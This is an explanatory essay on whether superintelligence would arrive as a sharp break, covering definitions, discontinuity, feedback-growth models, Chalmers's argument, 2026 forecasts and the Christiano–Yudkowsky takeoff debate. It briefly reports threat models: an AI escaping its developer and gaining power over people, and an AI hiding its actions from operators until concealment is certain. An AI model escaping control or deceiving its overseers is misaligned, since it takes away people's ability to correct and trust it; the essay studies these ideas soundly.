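# Would superintelligence be a sharp break, and could humans judge what lies beyond it?

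## What a sharp break and superintelligence mean

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers have argued since the 1960s about what would happen if people built one. They disagree about whether machine ability would jump suddenly from roughly human to far beyond it or rise continuously, however steeply. They also disagree about whether such a mind could understand or make things, such as a theory or a piece of music, that no human could ever grasp.

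Writers usually illustrate that last idea with animals. A slug crawling past a piano while a soloist plays a Mozart concerto misses the concerto entirely, rather than hearing a worse version of it than the audience does, and has no way of knowing that there was anything to miss. Humans might be in the same position relative to a greater mind.

In the analogy, a slug is to a human as a human is to a superintelligence. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed a version with insects in an email debate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar comparison about music in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), where he imagines a technologically enhanced person who, at the age of 170, listens to "music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak" (Muzak is piped background music). His comparison implies a smaller gap than the slug analogy does, because somebody raised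 on Muzak would still hear Mozart as music.

The slug analogy applies to humans only if three assumptions are true. First, minds must lie on a single scale, with enough room above humans for a gap as wide as the one between humans and slugs. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* instead proposes a nonlinear model of intelligence, in which an excellent result on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't justify any conclusion about broad ability. Second, there must be no threshold, passed by humans but not by slugs, beyond which a mind can come to understand anything intelligible. The physicist David Deutsch holds that there is one. Third, the concerto must have a value that exists even for creatures who can't appreciate it. The slug would be missing nothing if musical value were only a fit between certain sounds and certain nervous systems.

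### What counts as a superintelligence

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) quotes this forerunner of the modern definitions in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Bostrom's early paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* set a slightly weaker requirement, defining superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the most gifted people in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. The standard definition, from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, covers any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Sotos (2021) repeats it in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*.

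Because the definition says "virtually all" domains, a superintelligence might not surpass humans in music. Sotos gives the example of a superintelligence that beats humans in all but three of twenty domains, and music could be one of the three. Sotos uses the word "savant" for a system that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a protein-folding predictor. A machine that composed sublime music and could do nothing else would also be a savant, so incomprehensible art could appear before superintelligence does.

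*From HLAI to Superintelligence* (Chen, 2023) gives Bostrom's definitions of three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a software copy of a human brain. At ten thousand times normal speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together, across many very general domains, far outperform anything that exists today. It does best on problems that can be split into parts, which its members can solve in parallel and verify independently. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

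The slug analogy depends on the idea of quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, describes this as a mind that can do intellectual tasks humans cannot do in practice, though it may be no faster or better at the tasks they can do. Bostrom explains it by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a particular cognitive capacity with people who lack it. The definition therefore draws much of its meaning from the same gap between animals and humans as the analogy, so it gives the analogy little independent support.

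Vinge made a similar distinction in 1993. He called fast thinking alone "weak superhumanity", and held that "strong superhumanity" would take more than speed. His example was a dog's mind running very fast: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Each of Bostrom's forms has a different direct reach, meaning the tasks it is especially good at, but *Superintelligence 5* gives them all the same indirect reach, because each could eventually lead to the others. A dog's mind could not design a cleverer one, however fast it ran, so presumably this holds only for minds that can already do research.

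### Three meanings of discontinuity

Writers use "discontinuity" to mean a jump in a measured trend, a difference in kind between minds, or a point beyond which humans cannot predict what will happen.

The jump is the easiest to pin down. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by a group that researches the future of AI, defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would suggest, and sizes it by how many years early the progress arrived. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* works through an example. Some measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate, and 5 years have actually passed, so the jump is

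(800 − 600) ÷ 2 − 5 = 95 years.

AI Impacts reports jumps equal to ten or more years of progress at the past rate, and calls those of at least a hundred years large. The size of a jump depends on the measure and on the trend that the researcher fits to past data. For example, nuclear weapons were a jump of about seven thousand years in energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in the cost-effectiveness of explosives.

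A lasting increase in the rate of progress differs from a jump, and even a very large increase can occur without one being recorded. Suppose progress on the same measure speeds up twentyfold, to 40 units a year, and someone takes a reading every month. Each reading would be about 3.3 units higher than the last, which is 20 months of progress at the old rate and far less than ten years. After a couple of such readings, the researchers would probably treat the faster pace as the new trend.

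There is a break in kind between two minds when one can grasp something that the other could not grasp with any amount of time or teaching. This definition does not depend on dates or trends. Some arguments for such a break do not meet the condition about time. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares humans with finite-state machines, which are simple computers with a fixed memory. Such a machine cannot recognise every pattern that a computer with unlimited memory can. For instance, it cannot tell whether the brackets balance in strings of arbitrary length. The paper argues that people will likewise fail in practice to comprehend some explanations from a superintelligence, but it grants that humans with infinite time would belong to the same class of machine as the superintelligence. That concession matters a good deal to whether human understanding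 has a limit in principle, though it may make no difference within a human lifetime.

The horizon is a limit on forecasting. Vinge expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and called the event the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said science-fiction writers met this limit early because they try to write specific stories about what technology will do, and more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". In the debate with Finney and colleagues, he reduced his position to two claims: superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, could be hard or soft. The economist Robin Hanson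 had pressed Vinge for a testable claim about growth, and complained that his position amounted to "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

That complaint is fair about speed, but it doesn't refute Vinge's claim about understanding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who did expect a fast transition, separated the two in the same debate. He asked whether doubters would accept that in a million years the world would look to us as if it had gone through a singularity, if they ignored speed and considered only how unknowable it was. Vinge himself disliked the word "horizon" because it sounded to him like the technological horizons of the past, which flexible human minds had managed to accommodate. He expected a break in kind, more like the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human.

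Writers often combine several meanings of a sharp break. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concludes that all careful accounts of a technological singularity share three elements: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. He includes three ideas under discontinuity. The first is a turning point in human history, which might last a few hours or several decades. The second is a level of intelligence at which traditional measures such as IQ lose their meaning, as density does at the centre of a black hole. The third is a future that nobody can foresee, which he compares to an event horizon, the boundary from inside which no light escapes. The centre and the horizon of a black hole are different places. A turning point that takes decades need not involve a jump in anything, and a breakdown in IQ scores may only show the limits of IQ tests.

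The bundling makes it hard to see what critics are rejecting. Eden presents the physicist Eric Chaisson as accepting acceleration and superintelligence but rejecting discontinuity. Chaisson sees no grounds, on a cosmic scale, for calling this step "any more important than the past emergence of increasingly intricate complex systems". This is a claim about importance, so a reader could agree with it and still expect a jump next year, or music that no human can follow.

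Each kind of discontinuity can occur alone. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump, but ordinary human minds designed them, and other physicists could follow the design and calculate the blast. A break in kind can arise without a jump, since slugs and humans descend from a common ancestor through generations that each differed little from the last. A break in kind also doesn't always bring a horizon. A dog will never understand what a salary is, but it may know very well when its owner comes home from work. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes an example of a horizon on its own, which is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the twentieth, although everybody in both was *Homo sapiens*. A tenth-century baby raised in the twentieth century could have learned its physics. The forecast would have failed even if every trend in between had risen smoothly.

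### Predicting, understanding, appreciating and checking

The question "Could humans judge what a greater mind does?" is ambiguous in much the same way. Judging could mean predicting what the mind will do, understanding what it has done, appreciating the value of the result, or checking that the result is right. Even in chess, a person can do one of these without being able to do another.

The developers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know which moves it would make, but, as Yampolskiy notes, they could predict that it would try to win. Yampolskiy also offers a proof that nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions: anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition. At most this rules out predicting every decision,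 since even a novice can often tell that a grandmaster is about to recapture a queen. In replies to Vinge that Yampolskiy collects, Bostrom expects a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and expects competing agents to be partly predictable from economic rationality. Michael Nielsen adds that we can exclude some futures using the laws of physics.

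In his posts in the 1998 debate, Hal Finney made a similar argument using insects. An insect probably understands nothing in our sense of the word, so Finney asked whether its inbuilt model of the world correctly predicts what people do, at the insect's own level of detail. It often does. Butterflies avoid large animals, and people sometimes try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived alongside humanity. Humans might likewise draw some simple, correct conclusions about minds whose inner life is far beyond their understanding.

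People can come to understand something they failed to predict. Chess grandmasters, for example, can often explain after a game why a move they didn't foresee was strong. Yampolskiy therefore treats unpredictability and incomprehensibility as related but distinct. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, uses the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for the harder case, in which an agent wins by means that people could not have invented and "wouldn't understand even if we caught a glimpse of them in advance".

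Appreciating something means responding to its value, which requires no theory. Many concertgoers who love Mozart could not name a chord, and a trained analyst can explain every bar of a piece and still find it dull. Bostrom lists the capacity to understand and appreciate music under cognition, alongside humour and mathematics, so a greater mind could have more of it. He also says that cognition and emotion overlap, and it is far from obvious that a better reasoner would appreciate music better.

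Checking a solution is often easier than finding or explaining it. A chess beginner who could neither find nor explain a winning combination can still see at the end that the king has no escape. But checking requires a standard, such as checkmate, and a concerto has no equivalent.

### Warning time and evaluation

How much warning people would get depends largely on whether AI ability jumps. AI Impacts studies such jumps partly for this reason, since the plausible scenarios determine which research and interventions make sense now. If progress is steep but continuous, each system is some guide to the next, but after a large jump, experience with last year's system may be of little use. Vinge thought the decisive event would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers involved. However, a jump in ability need not produce an equal jump in effects. Sotos imagines a machine that becomes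 superintelligent in minutes and at once devises an unbeatable plan. If the plan requires transmitters every thousand feet across the world, somebody has to build them first, and people can interfere in the meantime.

Who can evaluate a machine's work depends on whether there is a break in kind and on what kind of judgment is needed. People can use a proof or a bridge design that they would never have found, and perhaps only half understand, if they can check it. If they can't, they have to trust the machine's track record, other machines, or the machine's own account of its work. For art, even a track record may be hard to establish, because an audience that could not appreciate the work might be unable to tell it from noise.

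## The case for a sharp break in capability

People who expect a sharp break usually start from the fact that designing AI is intellectual work. A machine that did this work well enough would help build a better machine, which would do the work better still. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, predicted an "explosion" once people put a good enough machine to work on designing its own successor. In a tighter version of the argument in 1965, he reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine, being better than people at every intellectual activity, would also be better at designing machines, and that human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good didn't say how large each improvement would be or how long it would take, and most of the later debate is about those two quantities.

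### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), turned Good's paragraph into an argument with three premises:

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

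Chalmers deliberately keeps the deadlines loose. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades, though he thinks reading "soon" as "within years" would not be unreasonable. The premises hold only without what he calls defeaters, such as a nuclear war, a successful ban on the research, or AI systems that are not motivated to build successors.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. The second premise depends on the method they use. People can already create human-level intelligence by having children, but getting better at conceiving them doesn't make the children more intelligent. Copying a brain in software has the same drawback, because a more accurate copy is not a more intelligent one. Chalmers expects the successful method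 to be extendible, meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems, and he thinks machine learning is such a method.

The third premise contains Good's idea. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its makers, and every system can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, the newest system is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original makers. This growth requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the gains instead halve with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

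Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He replies that even among humans, small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. His example is Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. But Turing also had training and colleagues that the average person lacks, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of intelligence alone. Chalmers also concedes that the argument depends on how intelligence is measured. If it works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as the logarithm, so he restricts it to measures that fit what we ordinarily mean by "far more intelligent".

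Chalmers gives another version for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. It needs only some ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming. Other abilities then improve to the extent that they correlate with programming, or with the ability to build systems that have them. He finds this more plausible for science than for happiness. Similarly, an explosion in programming ability would lead to superhuman composers only if better programmers were also better at composing, or at building machines that compose.

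This argument doesn't require a jump, since forty-nine steps of 10% spread over several decades would be a fairly smooth climb. Chalmers argues for a faster climb by adding that AI+ would probably run on much faster hardware than brains do. He also describes a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. In Yudkowsky's 1996 version, computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the researchers. Once the researchers are themselves programs, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physics rules out infinite speed, but Chalmers sees no reason to think that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits.

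### How strong the feedback has to be

A simple equation shows how much depends on the strength of the feedback:

dI/dt = c·I^r

Here I is the ability of AI, c sets the initial pace, and r says how strongly the present level of ability affects the rate of improvement. If I starts at 1 and c is 0.5 a year, three values of r give these results:

| Year | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
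| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.90 | 7.03 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | unbounded |

When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is exactly 1, ability doubles every 1.4 years forever. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. At r = 1.5, the first fourfold increase takes two years, the next takes one year and the next six months, matching Yudkowsky's timetable. The equation reaches infinity at year 4, but it would stop applying long before then because the machines would run short of chips, energy or possible improvements.

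After one year the three curves are within about 14% of one another, so they would be hard to tell apart with slightly noisy measurements. The r = 1.5 curve has no jump before year 4, because it passes through every level on the way up. But researchers who measured it only at the start, at year 3 and at year 3.9 would record 1, 16 and 1,600. A straight line through the first two readings rises by 5 units a year, which makes the last reading a jump of about 316 years by AI Impacts' method. With an exponential curve instead, the jump is about four years, too small for AI Impacts to report.

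The difference between a sharp break and very fast continuous progress might hardly matter to people living through it. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human breadth) acknowledges that an intelligence explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last. But it would look much like one if growth became fast enough soon enough. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The AI transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200, although the same tripling from 5 to 15 had led only to a minor paper about a benchmark.

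Steep feedback also magnifies small leads. If two projects follow the r = 1.5 curve a week apart, the leader is about 1% ahead at the start. Less than four days before year 4, it is nine times as capable as its rival.

Better AI does more and better research, which raises r, but the remaining improvements may be harder to find, which would lower it. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* defines the rate at which intelligence improves as optimization power, the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, the system's resistance to that effort. Once the AI does most of the work on itself, optimization power rises in proportion to its ability. If recalcitrance then stays constant, r is 1. If recalcitrance rises with the square root of ability, r is 0.5, and if it varies inversely with the square root, r is 1.5.

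Nobody has measured r for an AI that does all its own research, since no such AI exists. Economists have used the history of software to estimate a related number, which is how many times a program's efficiency doubles each time the total research effort behind it doubles. If that number is above 1 and AI takes over all the research, progress accelerates. Estimates for different kinds of software fall on both sides of 1, and they rely on rough guesses about the effort that went into each. Researchers are still working on the question, and in July 2026 Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, discussed a new economic model of it in a note called *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

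AI Impacts' main objection to the feedback argument is that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely move fast and far enough to dominate the world. For instance, a profitable company can invest in research that makes it more profitable, but it doesn't take over the economy. AI Impacts therefore asks for a strong reason to think the AI feedback loop is exceptional.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that an AI could improve itself in ways that people never could. Farming, science and computers all produced gains that led to further gains, but none of them let people enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the low-level algorithms their brains use. An AI could use its gains to make the equivalent changes to itself. Yudkowsky once asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil why a chart of Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, continued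 at the same pace past the point where a $1,000 computer was a billion times as powerful as a human brain, since such minds would presumably design chips faster than people do. Kurzweil suggested on the spot that the difficulty of improving chips might rise at the same rate as the designers' intelligence. Yudkowsky thinks it would be a strange coincidence if the difficulty rose sharply just as AI began doing the research.

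That is a good reply to anyone who expects progress to stall exactly at the human level. It is a weaker reply to anyone who points to a bottleneck that was there all along, such as the time it takes to build a factory or run an experiment. Some of the history that Yudkowsky collects also counts against him. Exponentially more computing power has produced only linear gains in chess programs' ratings, and he suspects that exponentially more spending on science has produced a roughly constant amount of progress each year. He concludes that no single law of returns covers all the cases, and that researchers should model the causes instead of picking a favourite historical curve. His own confidence comes partly from the rise of humans over apes, which he takes as a sign that returns to intelligence don't diminish sharply.

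### Arguments for a true jump

Everything described so far could happen along a continuous curve. A true jump would need a further cause, and people who argue for one have suggested a missing insight, a threshold, and existing computers that could do much more with better software.

Astral Codex Ten summarises Yudkowsky's argument about insight as a search for "the secret sauce". The Wright brothers built the first plane that could fly, rather than quadrupling the wingspan of a failed design. Intelligence may also depend on a fairly simple idea, in which case the first program to use it would be far better than any before it. In support of this, AI Impacts notes that evolution found human intelligence relatively quickly, and that the kinds of thinking needed to play Go might be nearly all that a large class of intellectual work requires.

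But people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. AI Impacts would want evidence that intelligence is simpler than other inventions, and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. Deep learning, the method behind current AI, may already be the missing idea. The remaining work would then mostly be adding hardware and making adjustments, which would normally bring steady progress. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objects that a slightly worse version of almost any invention comes first.

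The model for the threshold argument is the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in a Chicago rackets court in December 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of further neutrons that each neutron produced. The team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile of uranium and graphite six inches at a time, and at each step the radiation rose and then levelled off. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the radiation would keep rising. With k at only 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

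The climb was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. For the immediate neutrons alone, k was below 1. Had it been 1.0006, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky thinks self-improvement in an AI would similarly lead to "bottleneck or breakthrough", depending on the AI's level of ability. Below some level, its improvements to itself run out unless people help. Above that level, each improvement makes enough further ones possible to keep the process going. He doesn't claim to know where the level is, but his median guess in 2013 was well above an improved version of the programs that already optimise other programs, and significantly below a fast, massively parallel copy of the mathematician John von Neumann.

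This argument supports only a sudden change in the rate of growth. The number of neutrons in Fermi's pile rose along a smooth curve even after k passed 1. A jump in ability would require something more, such as a threshold at which AI suddenly becomes far more useful. AI Impacts doubts that such thresholds usually cause jumps in value, and gives the example of an imaginary gun. Suppose a gun is a hundred times more useful if its bullets travel just over 500 metres per second than if they travel just under. Manufacturers who can reach only 100 metres per second will then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach 500. When they succeed, bullet speed jumps, but the buyer pays so much more that value for money barely changes.

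This works if the manufacturers know the threshold is there. Fermi knew because he had calculated that the pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. Yudkowsky worries that nobody understands thinking nearly as well as Fermi understood neutrons, so developers could cross a threshold they hadn't planned or paid for. AI Impacts also considers the level at which AI starts to beat humans, but thinks this is too spread out to act as a threshold, because people vary in skill and machines overtake them on different tasks at different times.

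If software is what limits AI, a better algorithm could run at once on a huge stock of existing computers, a surplus Bostrom calls a hardware overhang. Yudkowsky expects an AI to look for such gains first, because small, quick returns can compound to more than large, slow ones. An investment that multiplies your resources by 1.001 every hour grows more than 6,000-fold in a year if you keep reinvesting, far more than one that returns a hundredfold at the end of the year. Rewriting code or renting computers takes hours or days, whereas building a chip factory takes years.

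Chess gives some idea of how far improvements in software can make up for weaker hardware. According to Yudkowsky's figures, Deep Blue performed 11.8 billion operations a second and was rated around 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, was rated 3,202 on an ordinary processor that performed 2.4 billion. However, programmers took roughly a decade to make that improvement, and it came from more than one program.

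The number of copies of an AI system could matter as much as the quality of its software. Finding a good AI design probably takes far more computing power than training one system, and training takes far more than running it. A company that had just trained its first successful system could therefore run vast numbers of copies straight away. AI Impacts replies that most software can be copied widely as soon as it is written. Millions of people can install a better audio player, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying therefore only amplifies a jump that has already happened. AI Impacts also asks why developers would leave so much cheap hardware unused until the last moment, since they would already have bought it if more computing power brought large gains.

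Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares return to the advantages of hardware in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transistors switch far faster than neurons fire, and engineers can copy a trained machine but not a trained person. They take this as evidence that intelligence can go far beyond the human level. Their warning doesn't depend on a sudden jump, though. In their illustrative story, an AI escapes from its developer and gains power over people well before it becomes superintelligent.

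### The forecast of an explosion in 2027

AI Impacts said it would find the feedback argument strong if quantitative models of the variables in the loop suggested very fast growth. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published several such models on November 10, 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers with no AI. The forecasters give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. AI that good would be close to superintelligence, which must greatly exceed human ability.

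The group has moved its dates both earlier and later. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described an intelligence explosion in 2027, which the group considered the single most likely year, though its median estimates were somewhat later. By August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* followed an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Overall, METR estimated about twice the earlier pace, and would not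 have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but would not explain why it lasted so long. METR's best guess was that AI itself accounted for about 80% of it. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's contribution. In August even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

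They then forecast in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", meaning its judgment about which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027. The share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated points to late 2027, and employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work point to mid-2028. The group's full model lets automation speed up further automation. Its median forecast is February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match the 1.7-fold effect, and later when they also require the runs to match the smaller effect of about 1.2-fold in May.

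The agreement between these dates is weaker support than it looks, because several of the methods use the same few months of data from one company. But most of the simple methods assume no further acceleration from automation, and two of them still give 2027, so the forecast doesn't depend entirely on a high value of r.

The METR report is evidence of faster progress, but not of a jump. A year at 1.9 times the old pace puts Anthropic 0.9 years ahead of its earlier trend, far short of AI Impacts' ten-year minimum for a jump. A doubling of the pace also doesn't prove that r is above 1. Adopting useful AI assistants may raise the pace once, whereas in an explosion it would have to keep rising. METR found that AI's contribution was growing and saw no serious bottleneck for the next 12 months, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR had little confidence in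 the second finding.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, saying it would help competitors, and that one sceptic complained the report "is missing too much". Infobae notes that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

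Some people who take the report seriously still think the forecast goes too far. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". Naam makes a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing such forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could finish with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted.

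Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less detail, so his figures don't directly contradict METR's. AI might be improving twice as fast on problems with clear answers and much more slowly on messy ones. Research involves plenty of both. If people still have to choose the questions and interpret unclear results, those tasks will limit how fast research moves once machines have sped up the rest.

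## The case for fast progress without a break

People who doubt there will be a sharp break don't necessarily expect slow progress. Christiano argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that AI would transform the world before anybody built a superintelligence, because weaker but already very powerful systems would come first. In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay in an online chat, where Yudkowsky replied to it passage by passage.

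Christiano argues that before people have an incredibly intelligent AI, they will probably have a slightly worse one. He also argues that the slightly worse one would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. The first claim is hard to deny. Most of the dispute is about the second, since a slightly worse technology may be much less useful.

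### Christiano's test

Christiano turned this into a forecast that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in one year, and over eight years before it first doubles in two. He also used this forecast to define a slow takeoff. World output now grows by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore be far faster than anything in modern economic history. In a fast takeoff, as Christiano describes it, growth might go from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period of around 30% growth in between.

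An intelligence explosion can pass this test. If world output followed the same feedback equation as a self-improving AI, with r at 1.5, a four-year doubling would end about six years before the first one-year doubling began. Growth of this kind fails the test only when r is above 3. So the test separates an explosion that builds up over years from one that comes with little warning, and a slow takeoff could still end in superintelligence.

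Christiano answers most arguments for a jump by saying that a worse version will come first. For example, he expects somebody to scale up a worse model before anyone scales up a good one, and an AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before one that is excellent at it. He thinks the history of technology mostly fits this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

### Many small improvements

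Hanson had defended gradual progress against Yudkowsky since the 2000s. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he describes intelligence as a large collection of tools, none fully general. Most of the value in ordinary tools comes from the specialised ones, and he sees no reason to expect mental tools to differ. A mind made of many such tools would normally improve a little at a time.

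Hanson calls progress "lumpy" if it comes in large chunks, and he thinks most progress is not lumpy. In every academic field, the few most-cited papers receive only a small fraction of all citations. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives have risen fairly smoothly since about 1800, and the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total gain. Big ideas also need many small supporting ones before they work well, which spreads out their effects. He accepted that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, was a lump, but thought it was no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

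People get more warning of human-level AI if progress comes in many small steps than if it comes in a few large ones. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on a single discovery that could come at any time, it has about a 0.5% chance of arriving next year. If it depends on a vast number of small discoveries and researchers have made only half of them, they will almost certainly not finish in the next five years.

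Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away, which now looks much too slow. But that doesn't show that progress has been lumpy, since many small improvements can also come quickly. His evidence from citations is weak, though, because citations measure how much attention a paper gets from researchers, which may greatly overstate or understate its effect on what machines can do.

AI Impacts considers one way AI could depart from this history, called "starting high". Its researchers don't count a rise from zero as a jump, because every new product rises from zero when somebody makes the first unit. But some things start well above zero. The first aeroplane was forty feet wide, and nobody had to build a much narrower one first. The first human-level AI might likewise start high on some measure that matters.

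AI Impacts replies that if the new ability mattered much, it would also cause a jump in some broader measure that people had long been improving, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, and that such jumps are rare. It uses the same reasoning in its reply about sudden deployment, saying that copying only amplifies a jump that has already happened.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse version usually comes first, but thinks this proves very little. An almost critical nuclear pile did come before the first critical one, but it was the same pile an hour earlier. He argues that "the real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways", even if people can look back after any sudden event and find some quantity that rose smoothly.

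Yudkowsky mainly disputes the inference that slightly worse technology has only slightly smaller effects. AlphaGo added only a little to earlier AI techniques, but it broke the trend in Go. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would wait to act until it was certain of hiding everything, so a small gain in ability could completely change its behaviour. Yudkowsky also asks where the company was that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. This last example is weak, because Amazon itself was such a company some years earlier.

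Christiano makes a better point about feedback when he argues that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky agrees, but thinks the gap could be a month or even an hour. Later in the chat, they disagree about whether the effects would change smoothly in between, and Yudkowsky again uses the example of the nuclear pile, where k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. At k = 0.999, one neutron leads to about a thousand in total before the chain dies out. At k = 1.001 there is no such limit, and after 10,000 generations there would be about 22,000 neutrons for every one at the start.

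However, the pile partly supports Christiano. One neutron leads to ten in total when k is 0.9 and to a hundred when it is 0.99, so anyone raising k gradually would see growing effects before reaching the threshold. How much warning they get depends on how quickly k rises. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic in May 2026. AI that is mediocre at improving AI has therefore existed for at least several months, which is longer than Yudkowsky's hour and much shorter than Christiano's four years.

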